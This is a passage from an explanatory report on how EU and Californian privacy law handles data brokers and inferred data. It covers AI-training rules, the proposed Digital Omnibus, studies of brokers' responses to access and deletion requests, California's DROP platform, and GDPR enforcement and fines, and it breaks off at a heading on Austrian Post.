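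The opinion also covers what happens after unlawful training. An authority can impose a fine, restrict the processing, or order the company to delete the unlawfully processed data or the model itself. If the model still contains personal data and its developer later uses it, the authority must examine whether the original violation makes that use unlawful too. A different company that takes over the model must take reasonable care to check how the developer obtained the data, for instance whether a court or authority has already found a violation. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, so the unlawful training does not make later use unlawful. Processing any personal data that users enter still needs its own legal basis.

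This last rule is important for brokers. Suppose Marta's broker had obtained its 10,000 survey answers illegally. An authority could fine it and have the answers deleted, but the broker could probably keep using the table of percentages drawn from them. The table would probably count as anonymous, because nobody can reconstruct an individual's answer from a few percentages. The broker would still need a legal basis for using Marta's records and, because the result is political, an exception under Article 9. The GDPR therefore applies when the broker attaches a result to a person, but it may not cover the general knowledge used to produce that result. Cofone's argument that data protection law neglects the ability to infer is strongest here.

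### The proposed right to reasonable inferences

Most of these rulings came after the best-known proposal for regulating inferences directly, *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute. The paper argued that data protection law gives people little control over what companies conclude about them. It relied partly on *YS and others* (2014), in which the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an asylum-seeker's file was not itself personal data. By the time the paper appeared, the Court had interpreted "personal data" more broadly in *Nowak*, but it had also limited how people can use their rights, holding that a candidate cannot use the right to rectification to correct exam answers afterwards.

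Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new duty for "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are difficult to verify and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to justify

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference,
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision, and
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

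Before scoring anyone on age, gender and address, a credit agency would have to justify treating an address as a sign of reliability. The person scored could afterwards challenge an inference that seems unreasonable.

Later case law has supplied parts of this proposal. *OT* and *Meta* restrict sensitive inferences more than the proposal would, because Article 9 prohibits them unless an exception applies, however reliable they are. *SCHUFA* and *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* let people contest scores and obtain reasons, and *SCHUFA* also refers to a GDPR recital that calls for appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures. But these protections apply only when an automated decision significantly affects the person. For other inferences that are not sensitive, a company has no clear duty to show beforehand that its data are relevant or that its method works, beyond the GDPR's general principles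 of fairness and accuracy. According to heise online, Austria's highest civil court accepts credit scores made without payment data, which are the kind of inference that Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted companies to justify.

German law came closer to the third requirement. Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act allowed the use of a credit score only if a scientifically recognised statistical method showed that the underlying data were relevant, and it forbade scores based on addresses alone. The Wiesbaden court that referred the *SCHUFA* case to the Court of Justice seriously doubted that EU law allowed Germany to make such a rule. The Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to examine.

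### The Digital Omnibus

Some of these answers may soon change, because on 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Under the proposal, whether information is personal would depend on whether the company holding it could identify the person, which resembles the approach in *EDPS v SRB*. Information would also not become personal merely because a later recipient could identify the person. This would help a broker that sells coded location traces to customers who can identify the people in them. PPC Land notes that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the proposal would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

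The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and to add an Article 88c letting companies develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. A further exception would have covered sensitive data that remain in AI systems despite efforts to remove them. An earlier leaked draft went further and limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, which would have undone *OT*. The Commission left this limit out of the published proposal.

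The Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed much of the rest. Its first draft dropped the new definition and the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. France welcomed this in *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), the Council's collection of governments' comments, because it kept the existing definition as the Court had most recently interpreted it. In April the Council's presidency proposed a separate article on pseudonymisation instead, according to a Council note.

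The governments changed their position on AI. Latvia had objected, in comments circulated by the Council of the EU, that a special exception for AI would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states opposed Article 88c. On 21 October 2026, they approved a version of it, now called Article 88bis, as part of their negotiating position. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises it as allowing companies to use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Many developers already claim this basis, but its legality is disputed.

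White reports that the Council's position leaves the definition as it is, while Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, calls it a relative definition. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the Court had already interpreted the existing wording as relative in *EDPS v SRB*. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, describes a draft from early October that still allowed pseudonymised data to count as non-personal for certain recipients, with added safeguards.

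noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the new article "digital expropriation". It argues that the text would automatically assume an overriding legitimate interest for anything done in the context of AI, including the use of decades-old posts and data about people who were never a company's customers. The Council added references to the right to object and to the duty to take technical and organisational measures, but noyb points out that both apply anyway. Others read the text less drastically. Cornelißen and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, place the processing under the ordinary legitimate interests provision of Article 6, with its weighing of interests. The disagreement is about how much of that weighing would survive in practice.

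The new article could benefit data brokers as well as companies like OpenAI and Google. If a broker's scoring software qualifies as an AI system, the broker could cite the article when it "operates" the system on people like Marta.

The Council's public reasons are mostly about simplicity. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) quotes the Irish minister Helen McEntee promising to "simplify and streamline the EU's digital rulebook" while keeping high privacy standards. Legal certainty is a better argument for the AI provision. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* made that argument when an earlier draft mentioned AI training only in a recital. If developers are going to rely on legitimate interests anyway, an explicit rule spares them years of litigation. But noyb objects to this because litigation could have established that some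 of the training is illegal.

Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but noyb names Germany as a supporter. According to Ströbele Romero, Germany had pressed for further cuts to the GDPR, so if Germany did vote against the position, it was not necessarily objecting to the AI article.

None of this is law yet, and the existing definition and the Court's rulings continue to apply until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text. Their negotiations can begin only when Parliament has its own position, which Rudl and Ströbele Romero expect in February 2027. Of Parliament's two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants "a real deregulation agenda". Their committees' joint draft of June 2026 largely keeps the safeguards on individual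 rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December 2026 that Parliament had paused its talks because of a split within the People's Party, which may delay its position beyond February.

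## What happens when people ask brokers to disclose or delete their data

People in the EU already have rights of access, erasure and objection, whatever happens to the Digital Omnibus. Marta could use them today if she knew which companies to write to, but the EU has no register of brokers, so she would have to guess. She would then have to prove to each company that she is the person in its files, without knowing what the files contain. She could not easily check their answers, and a broker that deleted her data might buy it again a few months later.

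The best measurements of how brokers handle such requests come from California. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets residents demand a copy of their data, have data deleted and opt out of its sale. California also makes brokers register every year with its privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, which publishes the list. Researchers could therefore write to every listed broker and calculate what share replied. Their results show how brokers respond under Californian law, which is narrower than the GDPR in some respects. For example, the CCPA does not cover information from public records, so a broker there can lawfully withhold records that a European broker would have to disclose.

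### Asking for a copy

In late 2024 and early 2025, van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues went through all 543 entries in the register for *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025). They dropped 89, mostly duplicates and brokers with dead websites or no working contact details. A team member who lives in California sent access requests to the remaining 454.

Sending the requests took just under ten hours. Almost every broker wanted a name and an email address, and 42% wanted at least part of a home address. Forty-five asked for sensitive items such as a copy of an identity card, a selfie or some digits of a Social Security number. The researcher supplied what the brokers asked for, which meant giving six of them the full Social Security number. Four of those six never answered.

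Of the brokers contacted, 195 (43%) never answered. About half replied within the 45-day legal limit, and another 5% replied late. Most of those that replied said they had no data on the researcher, and only 22 sent any data. Five of the 22 returned little more than what the researcher had given them, and six sent a copy of the researcher's public LinkedIn profile. One sent a car insurance record that included seven of the eight characters of a housemate's driving licence number.

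Three or four brokers (the paper gives both figures) sent data they had inferred about the researcher for advertising. Some of these files had thousands of entries. They listed the researcher in several age ranges at once, and two brokers had wrongly inferred that the researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish. The team could not measure how many brokers held inferences but left them out of their responses.

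The researchers also couldn't check the brokers that reported having no data. At least one broker that never replied clearly had data, because its identity quiz had offered the researcher's exact address as one of the answers. But some of the replies reporting no data may have been lawful. The CCPA excludes public records and, as van Kempen and colleagues read it, lets brokers leave out anything they collected more than 12 months earlier. The study also tested only one person, and brokers may hold more data about someone who is older or has lived in the state longer.

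### Policies and request forms

California's Delete Act of 2023 requires data brokers to post yearly figures on how many requests of each type they received, how many they granted and how long they took. For *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026), Gueorguieva, King and colleagues read the privacy policies of all 522 brokers registered in 2025. Six weeks after the deadline of 1 July 2025, 9.2% met all the reporting requirements and 45% had posted no figures. California can fine a broker $200 a day for failing to register or to delete data on time, but not for failing to post the figures.

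This is a strict test of a paperwork duty, and a broker could fail it even if it answers every request. The second part of the study is closer to what Marta would experience. The researchers examined the request forms and instructions of 250 brokers and weighted the results to represent the whole register. They found that 43% of brokers offered no way to use at least one of the rights, 10% had a broken link or an address that didn't work, and 37% demanded proof of identity for requests where the law forbids it. One opt-out form required users to solve eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row.

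Of the brokers that had reported few or no requests, 55% left a right off their request form, compared with 18% of those that had reported many. Low request numbers may therefore reflect incomplete forms as much as a lack of interest.

Brokers that published figures reported granting more than 80% of most types of request, but these figures are hard to rely on. When the state released its own registry data for the same year, Gueorguieva and colleagues could match 457 brokers across the two sources, and only 27 had given the same numbers in both. The researchers did not request anyone's data, so the study has no evidence on inferences.

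### Requests from people who do not exist

In 2024 California's registered brokers reported 4 million requests for a copy of personal data, compared with 58 million for deletion and 99 million to opt out of sale. In *Let My Data Go*, van Kempen, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2026) tested the two more common types using two invented Californians. Between October and December 2025 they sent 322 brokers a deletion request from one and 358 an opt-out request from the other. For each type, they left out more than 80 brokers because these asked for things the team could not or would not fake, such as Social Security numbers.

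About 70% of the brokers never told the man what they had done about his deletion request. Many seem to have treated their web form's confirmation page as the answer. That may be enough if they delete data at once, but the person can't tell whether they did. A few (2.5%) said they had deleted the man's data, although there had never been any, so a confirmation message is weak evidence of deletion. For opt-outs, 22% broke the rule against identity checks. Three brokers started sending marketing emails to the invented people.

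The two researchers who sent the requests, both computer science students in their twenties, needed about 45 hours between them. People can pay a company such as DeleteMe or Optery to do this work, but an earlier study that van Kempen and colleagues cite tested ten such services and found none fully effective.

Because the two people did not exist, the study cannot show whether brokers delete real records, let alone inferred ones. The team suggests a better test, in which real people request deletion and later send an access request to see what is left. None of the three studies did this or measured how often brokers disclose or delete the inferences they hold.

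### Tests under the GDPR

Europe has no register of data brokers, so researchers there cannot draw a sample of them or calculate what share ignores requests. The GDPR tests that van Kempen and colleagues cite for comparison mostly concern websites and apps, often ones the researchers had used themselves. Most are also old. Between 2018 and 2021, 57% to 93% of the companies in these tests replied. The closest to a test of brokers was in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, when Urban and colleagues wrote to 36 online tracking companies and 58% answered. In 2024, Take and colleagues studied 20 websites that sell reports on individuals. At least 82% responded, but the researchers sent some requests under the GDPR and others under the CCPA and did not report the results separately.

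These rates do not show that European brokers behave better than Californian ones. A company whose website has millions of users can check a request against their accounts, and it may not want to annoy its customers.

An access request can reveal inferred data when people know which company to ask. For a recent European analysis, noyb used files that people had obtained from the agency CRIF. Because noyb started with people who had received a file, its analysis doesn't show what share of requests CRIF answers.

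Gueorguieva and colleagues note that some academics have proposed a European register like California's. Such a register would at least let researchers repeat these studies under the GDPR.

### California's single deletion request

The Delete Act also made California build a platform that sends one request to every registered broker. The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, opened to residents in January 2026. They enter their name, date of birth, postcodes, email addresses and phone numbers, and can add other identifiers, such as a phone's advertising ID. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that the platform immediately turns these details into hashes, which are strings of characters that stand in for the originals. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to download the hashes and match them to their own records at least once every 45 days.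 Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow* mentions a new law that shortens the cycle to 30 days.

An ordinary CCPA deletion request covers only data that a company collected from the person, so it is of little use against a broker. DROP also requires brokers to delete data from other sources and any inferences they have drawn. If Marta lived in California, the broker would have to delete her "likely supporter" label and the records of her magazine subscription and shop visits, but it could keep the general statistics it used to score her.

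Deletion depends on the broker finding the person's records. A broker that stores shop visits under a device number will find them only if the person has entered their phone's advertising ID, which iPhone owners need a separate app to see. Brokers may also keep data they collected directly from the person and data that other laws exempt, and they don't have to delete backup copies until they next use them.

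According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*, a broker that acquires someone's data again after deleting it must delete it in the next cycle, and it may not sell or share new data about anyone who has asked for deletion. According to Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*, the fine for ignoring requests is $200 per person per day. A broker that ignored requests from 1,000 people for 30 days could therefore owe $6 million.

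About 450,000 people had signed up for California's DROP platform by August 2026, and more than 600,000 by late November. *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*, from PPC Land, puts the number of Californians who use the internet at roughly 35 million, so less than 2% of them had signed up. According to the compliance company Clym, CalPrivacy said that only about 30% of brokers were processing requests in the first week of August. But brokers had 45 days to do so, so this doesn't show that the rest were ignoring the law.

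The agency's later figures are much better. In October it said that more than 150 brokers had reported deleting a typical user's data. Its departing director, Tom Kemp, has since said that each user has obtained more than 200 deletions on average (Smalley, 2026, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*).

Brokers report these numbers themselves. *The Fine Print* (Tobin, 2026), a series on the privacy company Sirveil's blog, explains that a broker answers each request with one of four codes: deleted, opted out of sale, exempt or not found. "Deleted" can mean a single email address or a file with thousands of entries, and nobody outside the company has checked that the data is gone. Independent audits don't begin until 2028. Journalists may test compliance sooner, since The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers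 to help do so.

Even so, the October figure of more than 150 out of some 660 brokers is nearly a quarter, whereas in the access study only about 5% of brokers had sent the researcher any data in 2025. Some of this gap may come from the exceptions to the right of access, and some from DROP users entering several email addresses and phone numbers, which makes a match more likely. Some brokers that reported having nothing on the researcher had probably also not looked very hard.

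The *Data Broker Issue Brief* (2026) from FPF, a US privacy think tank, says Connecticut plans to copy the platform. The brief also warns that such tools can put people at risk if their operators do not secure them properly.

### Continuing duties for brokers

A failed deletion request is a nuisance for most people, but it is dangerous for victims of stalking and domestic abuse, the focus of *Brokering Safety* (Sharma, Kadri and Adler, 2026). Sharma, Kadri and Adler quote a woman they call Ella, whose former boyfriend almost killed her. She changed her name, city, phone number and career, but he kept finding her. She spent hundreds of hours searching broker websites for her details and asking for their removal, but the details returned. Some brokers require a restraining order or police report from victims, which forces them to relive the abuse for a stranger at a data company.

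Under the proposal, a victim would need to make only one request. Every broker would then have to find and remove all information that could lead to her, and keep it from coming back through data purchases or automated collection. A regulator would audit the brokers and take complaints. The US Do Not Call Registry already works somewhat like this. People enter their phone number once, and telemarketers must keep checking the list.

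Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for putting the work on brokers. First, it is fair, because brokers profit from creating the risk, much as a factory should clean up its own pollution. Second, a company whose business is linking records to people can search its own database for Ella far more easily than Ella can search hundreds of companies.

DROP now does some of this, but *Brokering Safety* criticises the Delete Act on two points. The act left the technical details to later rules, which might have turned out weak. It also covers everyone, which is legally risky according to the article because US brokers claim a free-speech right to publish personal information. A law limited to abuse victims would be easier to defend in court. This free-speech problem is American, so a European version would have less reason to exclude anyone. A victims-only system would also need rules for who counts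 as a victim, which could bring back the demand for police reports.

A broker that deletes all of Ella's data cannot recognise her when her data arrives in the next delivery, so it has to keep something to compare new records with. California's rules address this by requiring brokers to keep the minimum they need to continue honouring a deletion request.

Cofone's *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* also proposes that brokers alert others in the supply chain. The GDPR already has a limited form of that duty. Under Article 19, a controller that erases someone's data must tell every recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Marta's broker deleted her label at her request, it would normally have to inform the party's campaign office. It would not have to tell the publisher and the app company that had sold it her records,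 and they could keep selling those records to other brokers.

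## From complaint to fine: how authorities enforce the GDPR

If a broker ignores Marta's access request, or deletes her data and buys it again a month later, she can complain to a supervisory authority for free. But if the broker operates across the EU, her complaint may have to pass through two national authorities, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and one or more courts before the broker pays anything.

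### Where a complaint goes

Marta can complain to the authority where she lives or works, or where the violation happened. If she lives in Austria and the broker has its main European office in Dublin, the Austrian authority sends the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which becomes the lead authority. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop, because the company answers to a single regulator. Authorities in other countries where the company affects people can comment on the outcome and object to it.

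The authorities first have to establish which of them will lead the case. They started 1,173 procedures to decide this in 2025, according to the EDPB's annual report, *Clarity in action* (2026). An authority can also reject a complaint at this stage as inadmissible. MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases* points out that authorities have differed on what a complaint must contain, so whether it was accepted could depend on where the person filed it.

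Under Article 78 of the GDPR, Marta can sue an authority that does not handle her complaint or goes three months without updating her on it. This helps if the authority is silent, but the authority may tell her only that the investigation is continuing.

### The investigation

The GDPR sets no deadline for investigations. Many complaints end early in what authorities call an amicable resolution, where the company gives the person what they asked for and the authority closes the case. According to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 315 valid cross-border complaints in 2025, concluded 208 and rejected or dismissed 34. It also submitted 163 amicable resolutions to the other authorities, 41% more than in 2024.

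A resolution might be the best result available to Marta, because she could have her file within months, but the broker would still be free to ignore the next person. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in 2023 that 83% of cross-border complaints to Ireland ended in such resolutions. Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association* adds that EDPB guidelines advise against them for repeated offences or cases that affect many people.

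An authority can also respond to complaints by opening its own general inquiry. On 21 September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data. The case began with a complaint in 2018, but the Commission formally acted on its own initiative. According to Euractiv's *Confidentialité des données de localisation*, the inquiry took more than six years and covered violations between May 2018 and February 2020. An own-initiative inquiry can examine a company's whole practice instead of one person's file, but the people who complained are usually not parties to it and have little influence on its course.

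If the Irish authority rejects Marta's complaint, the Austrian authority issues the rejection, so that she can challenge it before an Austrian court. It is unclear whether she could do the same after an amicable resolution.

### Objections and the Board's decision

When the lead authority finishes investigating, it sends a draft decision to the other authorities, which have four weeks to object. Any that object must explain what is wrong with the draft, for instance that it overlooks a violation or proposes too small a fine. The lead authority can revise the draft. If it refuses, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months in a complex case. After that, a simple majority is enough. The lead authority then has a month to issue a final decision that follows the EDPB's decision.

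The case against WhatsApp went through all these steps. In December 2018, after complaints from users and non-users, the Irish authority began to investigate whether WhatsApp told people enough about what it did with their data. The authority circulated a draft decision in December 2020, and other authorities objected. The Board found violations of the GDPR and required the Irish authority to change the planned penalties, including the fine. In August 2021 the Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million.

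This stage has often made Irish decisions stricter. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, by 2023 the Board had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions on violations in European cases. noyb reports that its two largest cases against Meta had to go through the Board before Ireland imposed fines of almost €1.6 billion. The Irish authority challenged parts of three Board decisions in court, arguing that they exceeded the Board's powers, and lost in January 2025.

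The Board issued no binding decisions in 2025, which it attributes to growing consensus among the authorities. That may be right, since a lead authority that knows what its colleagues will object to can write a stricter draft from the start. But the Board would also have less to decide if more complaints ended in amicable resolutions, or if other authorities had become less willing to object.

Complainants are in a weak position at this stage. In one of the Meta cases, the complainant asked the Board for access to its file. The Board refused because its decision had not harmed the complainant. In July 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, ruled that the right to see the file does not depend on such harm. The European Commission has appealed.

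An authority that believes people need immediate protection can use a faster procedure. It can act within its own country for up to three months and ask the Board for an urgent decision, which is due within two weeks. In 2023, the Board used this procedure to demand final measures against Meta's use of personal data for behavioural advertising.

### Appeals and *WhatsApp v EDPB*

A company has 28 days to appeal against an Irish decision, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026). WhatsApp appealed in the Irish courts and also sued the EDPB before the General Court. In December 2022 the General Court refused to hear the case against the EDPB because it regarded the EDPB's decision as an intermediate step. It told WhatsApp to challenge the final Irish decision before an Irish court.

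On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned this in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026). It reasoned that the Board's decision bound all the authorities and settled every question before the Board, so Ireland could not change the result. The Board's decision therefore directly affected WhatsApp, which may challenge it before the EU courts. The General Court must now consider for the first time whether WhatsApp broke the rules, more than seven years after the investigation began.

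The ruling is hard to fault in principle. If the EDPB decides that a company has broken the law, a court should be able to review that decision, and the Irish authority is poorly placed to defend findings it had resisted. The drawback is a second lawsuit about the same fine. The EDPB lists seven other pending actions, most of them filed in 2023, in which Meta, WhatsApp or TikTok asks the General Court to annul an EDPB decision. An Irish judge hearing one of these companies' appeals has good reason to wait for the General Court, because its judgment could remove the basis for the fine.

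### Who has paid

In Ireland, a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it. If the company does not appeal, the authority has to ask a court for confirmation. If the company appeals, the authority cannot collect the fine until the case is over. The company then has 28 days to pay, and the money goes to the Irish state.

The Data Protection Commission publishes a list of its fines and their status. By 20 April 2026 it had imposed €4.04 billion and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. A single fine against Meta accounted for €17 million of the amount collected. Most of the others who paid were public bodies, banks and small organisations, but one was a credit agency, the Irish Credit Bureau, which paid €90,000. Almost the entire unpaid sum came from eleven entries against Meta, WhatsApp, TikTok and LinkedIn, all under appeal. Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp owed about 70% of it.

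The Google fine raised the Irish total to about €4.5 billion. Companies had paid barely €20 million of that by September (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026). Google has since challenged the fine in the High Court (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026).

An unpaid fine can still affect a company. Meta's Irish subsidiary has set aside €4 billion for data protection fines, according to The Irish Times' *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026). The company evidently expects to pay much of it, but it can use the money until then.

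Companies do not always win their appeals. TikTok appealed against a €530 million fine for sending European users' data to China. In June 2026, the High Court upheld the fine but told the authority to reconsider its order suspending the transfers, according to *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). TikTok would then have to pay, but the transfers might continue.

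Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over its behavioural advertising and ordered it to comply with the GDPR. A Luxembourg court annulled the fine on 12 March 2026. The Court of Justice had since developed its case law on fines, and the CNPD must now examine whether Amazon was at least negligent. But the court agreed with the CNPD that Amazon could not rely on legitimate interests, a legal basis that data brokers also use. The CNPD (2026) emphasises that Amazon had complied with the order before the hearing.

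### Why the totals differ

Three sources give very different totals for GDPR fines. The EDPB collects figures from the national authorities each year. The law firms CMS and DLA Piper each total the fines since 2018, CMS in its GDPR Enforcement Tracker report and DLA Piper in its *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026).

| Source | Period | Countries | Total | Amazon's €746 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
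| EDPB | 2025 | EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway | €1.15 or €1.16 billion | Outside the period |
| CMS | 2018 to 1 March 2026 | EU and UK | €6.11 billion | Left out |
| DLA Piper | May 2018 to 10 January 2026 | EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, UK | €7.1 billion | Included |

Amazon's fine accounts for about three quarters of the roughly €1 billion gap between the two law firms' totals. DLA Piper finished its survey before the court annulled the fine, while CMS made an exception to its cut-off date to remove it, according to *Methodology & Contacts* (2026). CMS also counts only published fines for which it knows the amount, date and company, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

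The EDPB's report gives two totals for 2025, €1,145,760,374 in the text and €1,160,958,216 in a table by country. The table adds up correctly. The difference is almost as large as Poland's €15.3 million, so the lower figure may date from before the Board had Poland's results. CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026) supports a total of this size. It gives an increase of €488 million since the previous report, which would be €1.23 billion with Amazon's fine added back.

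The number of fines is much less certain than their value. The authorities reported 2,161 fines to the EDPB for 2025, but the CMS tracker grew by only 502 entries in about a year. The tracker records the large fines but misses most of the small ones, as CMS acknowledges.

Neither the number nor the total value of an authority's fines is a good guide to how strict it is. Slovakia imposed 542 fines in 2025, a quarter of the European total, but they averaged only €865. Ireland imposed four, totalling €530.8 million, of which €530 million was a single fine against TikTok. The other three were against a university, a government department and an education board.

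Totals reported as "GDPR fines" include some fines imposed under other laws. France reported €487 million in fines for 2025, of which €475 million came from two cookie cases, €325 million against Google and €150 million against the company that runs the Shein shopping site. The EDPB's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* shows that France fined Google under French cookie and marketing laws. The one-stop shop does not apply to these laws, so France did not have to send the case to Ireland. Apart from the two French fines and TikTok's, fines across Europe that year totaled about €156 million.

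### How often a case ends in a fine

*Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (noyb, 2025) uses EDPB statistics to calculate the share of cases that ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, counting both complaints and investigations that authorities started themselves. The share was highest in Slovakia, at 6.84%, and lowest in the Netherlands, at 0.03%. It was 0.26% in Ireland and 0.10% in France.

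noyb's chairman, Max Schrems, concludes that the authorities lack the will to enforce the law. As a comparison, noyb cites Spain, which issued 3.7 million speeding tickets in 2022 but only 378 data protection fines for 15,128 complaints. The comparison is unfair to the authorities, because a speed camera has already recorded a violation, while a complaint is only an allegation. Some complaints are unfounded, and several may concern the same violation. However, these problems are unlikely to explain most of the result. If half of all the cases had been baseless, the share of the remaining cases that ended in a fine would still have been only 2.6%.

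Authorities have reason to regard fines as a poor measure of their work, because they can also issue warnings and reprimands, prohibit processing or order a company to answer a request. In October 2025, for example, Austria ordered Microsoft to give information about the data it had collected through school software and to delete unnecessary cookies. The order required Microsoft to change its practices without imposing a fine. The CNPD makes the same argument about Amazon, which no longer owes a fine but whose practices, the CNPD says, now comply with the law in the areas it had investigated.

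noyb replies that fines are what makes companies obey. In its survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a decision with a fine against their own company would lead its managers to choose more compliance, and 61.5% said this of fines against other organisations. These are opinions about what would work, collected by an organisation that campaigns for more fines. But the Amazon case does not refute them, because Amazon changed its practices while it was still facing a fine of €746 million. It might have been slower to obey an order that came without one.

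For a person with a complaint, the number of orders matters at least as much as the number of fines. Unlike a fine, an order to delete Marta's label would help her directly.

### Staff and budgets

Authorities often blame delays on a lack of money, and the Irish one has asked for another €10 million to hire staff, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). The EDPB's secretariat, which drafts the Board's binding decisions and helps defend them in court, had 47 staff in 2025, and the whole Board had a budget of €8.8 million. The Board was a party to 15 court cases that year. The secretariat's head, Isabelle Vereecken, says that staffing no longer matches the workload.

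A larger budget does not necessarily lead to more fines. noyb points to the Dutch authority, whose budget grew by 62% within four years without a significant increase in fines. In 2023 its budget was almost €37 million and it imposed €1.98 million in fines. noyb suggests that stronger enforcement could bring in enough fines to cover the rest of the budget. But an authority that depended on fines for income would have an incentive to pursue the companies that can pay most, and the largest platforms already take up much of the authorities' attention.

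### Companies outside the main path

Nine of the ten largest fines since 2018 were against big technology companies, according to DLA Piper. This makes sense partly because a decision about Facebook affects hundreds of millions of people. CMS also names complaints as one of the main causes of investigations, and people complain about companies they know. Of the cross-border complaints that Ireland had received by 2023, 87% concerned big technology companies.

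A mid-sized broker attracts far less attention. Its authority may receive no complaints about it and would then have to find the company itself. If the broker works mainly in one country, the case stays with that country's authority, and the others cannot object to a lenient decision. The resulting fine may be too small to be noticed abroad, like the €40,000 that Belgium imposed on the data broker Infobel in November 2025. CMS sorts fines into sectors such as healthcare, real estate and hospitality but has no category for data brokers, so its totals don't show how much brokers have paid.

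A broker with no office in the EU is outside the one-stop shop. The GDPR still applies if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there, and each national authority can act on its own. The Austrian authority could therefore decide Marta's case without waiting for Ireland. But the broker may ignore the decision, and the Austrian authority cannot easily search its offices or seize its money. Another country's authority would also have to run its own investigation to protect its residents.

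The authorities have begun to coordinate such cases for AI companies. In 2025 the EDPB widened its ChatGPT taskforce to cover generative AI, so that authorities can share information about investigations into companies with no establishment in Europe. The taskforce does not cover foreign brokers that calculate scores with ordinary statistics, as Marta's does.

### The new procedural rules

The EU has adopted *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* of 26 November 2025 to speed up cross-border cases. It came into force on 1 January 2026 (McCann FitzGerald, *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*) and will apply from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, 2025).

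The regulation sets common criteria for admitting complaints, so it should matter less where Marta files hers. It also normally gives the lead authority 15 months to investigate, which the authority can extend by 12 months in the most complex cases. A separate procedure for simple cases has a limit of 12 months. Authorities can also close a complaint early if the company has ended the violation and the complainant does not object.

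If Marta complains in April 2027 and the authorities quickly agree that Ireland leads, the Irish authority should therefore finish investigating around July 2028, or July 2029 if the case is especially complex. That would be much faster than the Google inquiry. The time limits would have made less difference to WhatsApp's case, in which the Irish authority took 24 months to produce a draft, three months less than the extended limit. The Board and the Irish authority then took another eight months to reach a final decision, and the appeals have since lasted more than five years.

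The new deadlines do not cover those appeals or change the Irish rule that a court must confirm a fine before a company has to pay. Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement* explains that the regulation covers only cross-border cases that people file or authorities open after 2 April 2027. An Austrian complaint about an Austrian credit agency will normally have no new deadline. Nor will a complaint about a broker with no office in the EU, because the GDPR's definition of cross-border processing requires at least one establishment there.

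## What enforcement achieved against data brokers and advertising firms

Data brokers hardly appear in the statistics on fines, but European authorities have decided several cases against them and against advertising firms that pass on similar data. In the best-documented case, the Austrian authority banned the product within five weeks but took more than seven years to impose a fine that withstood challenge.

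### Austrian Post

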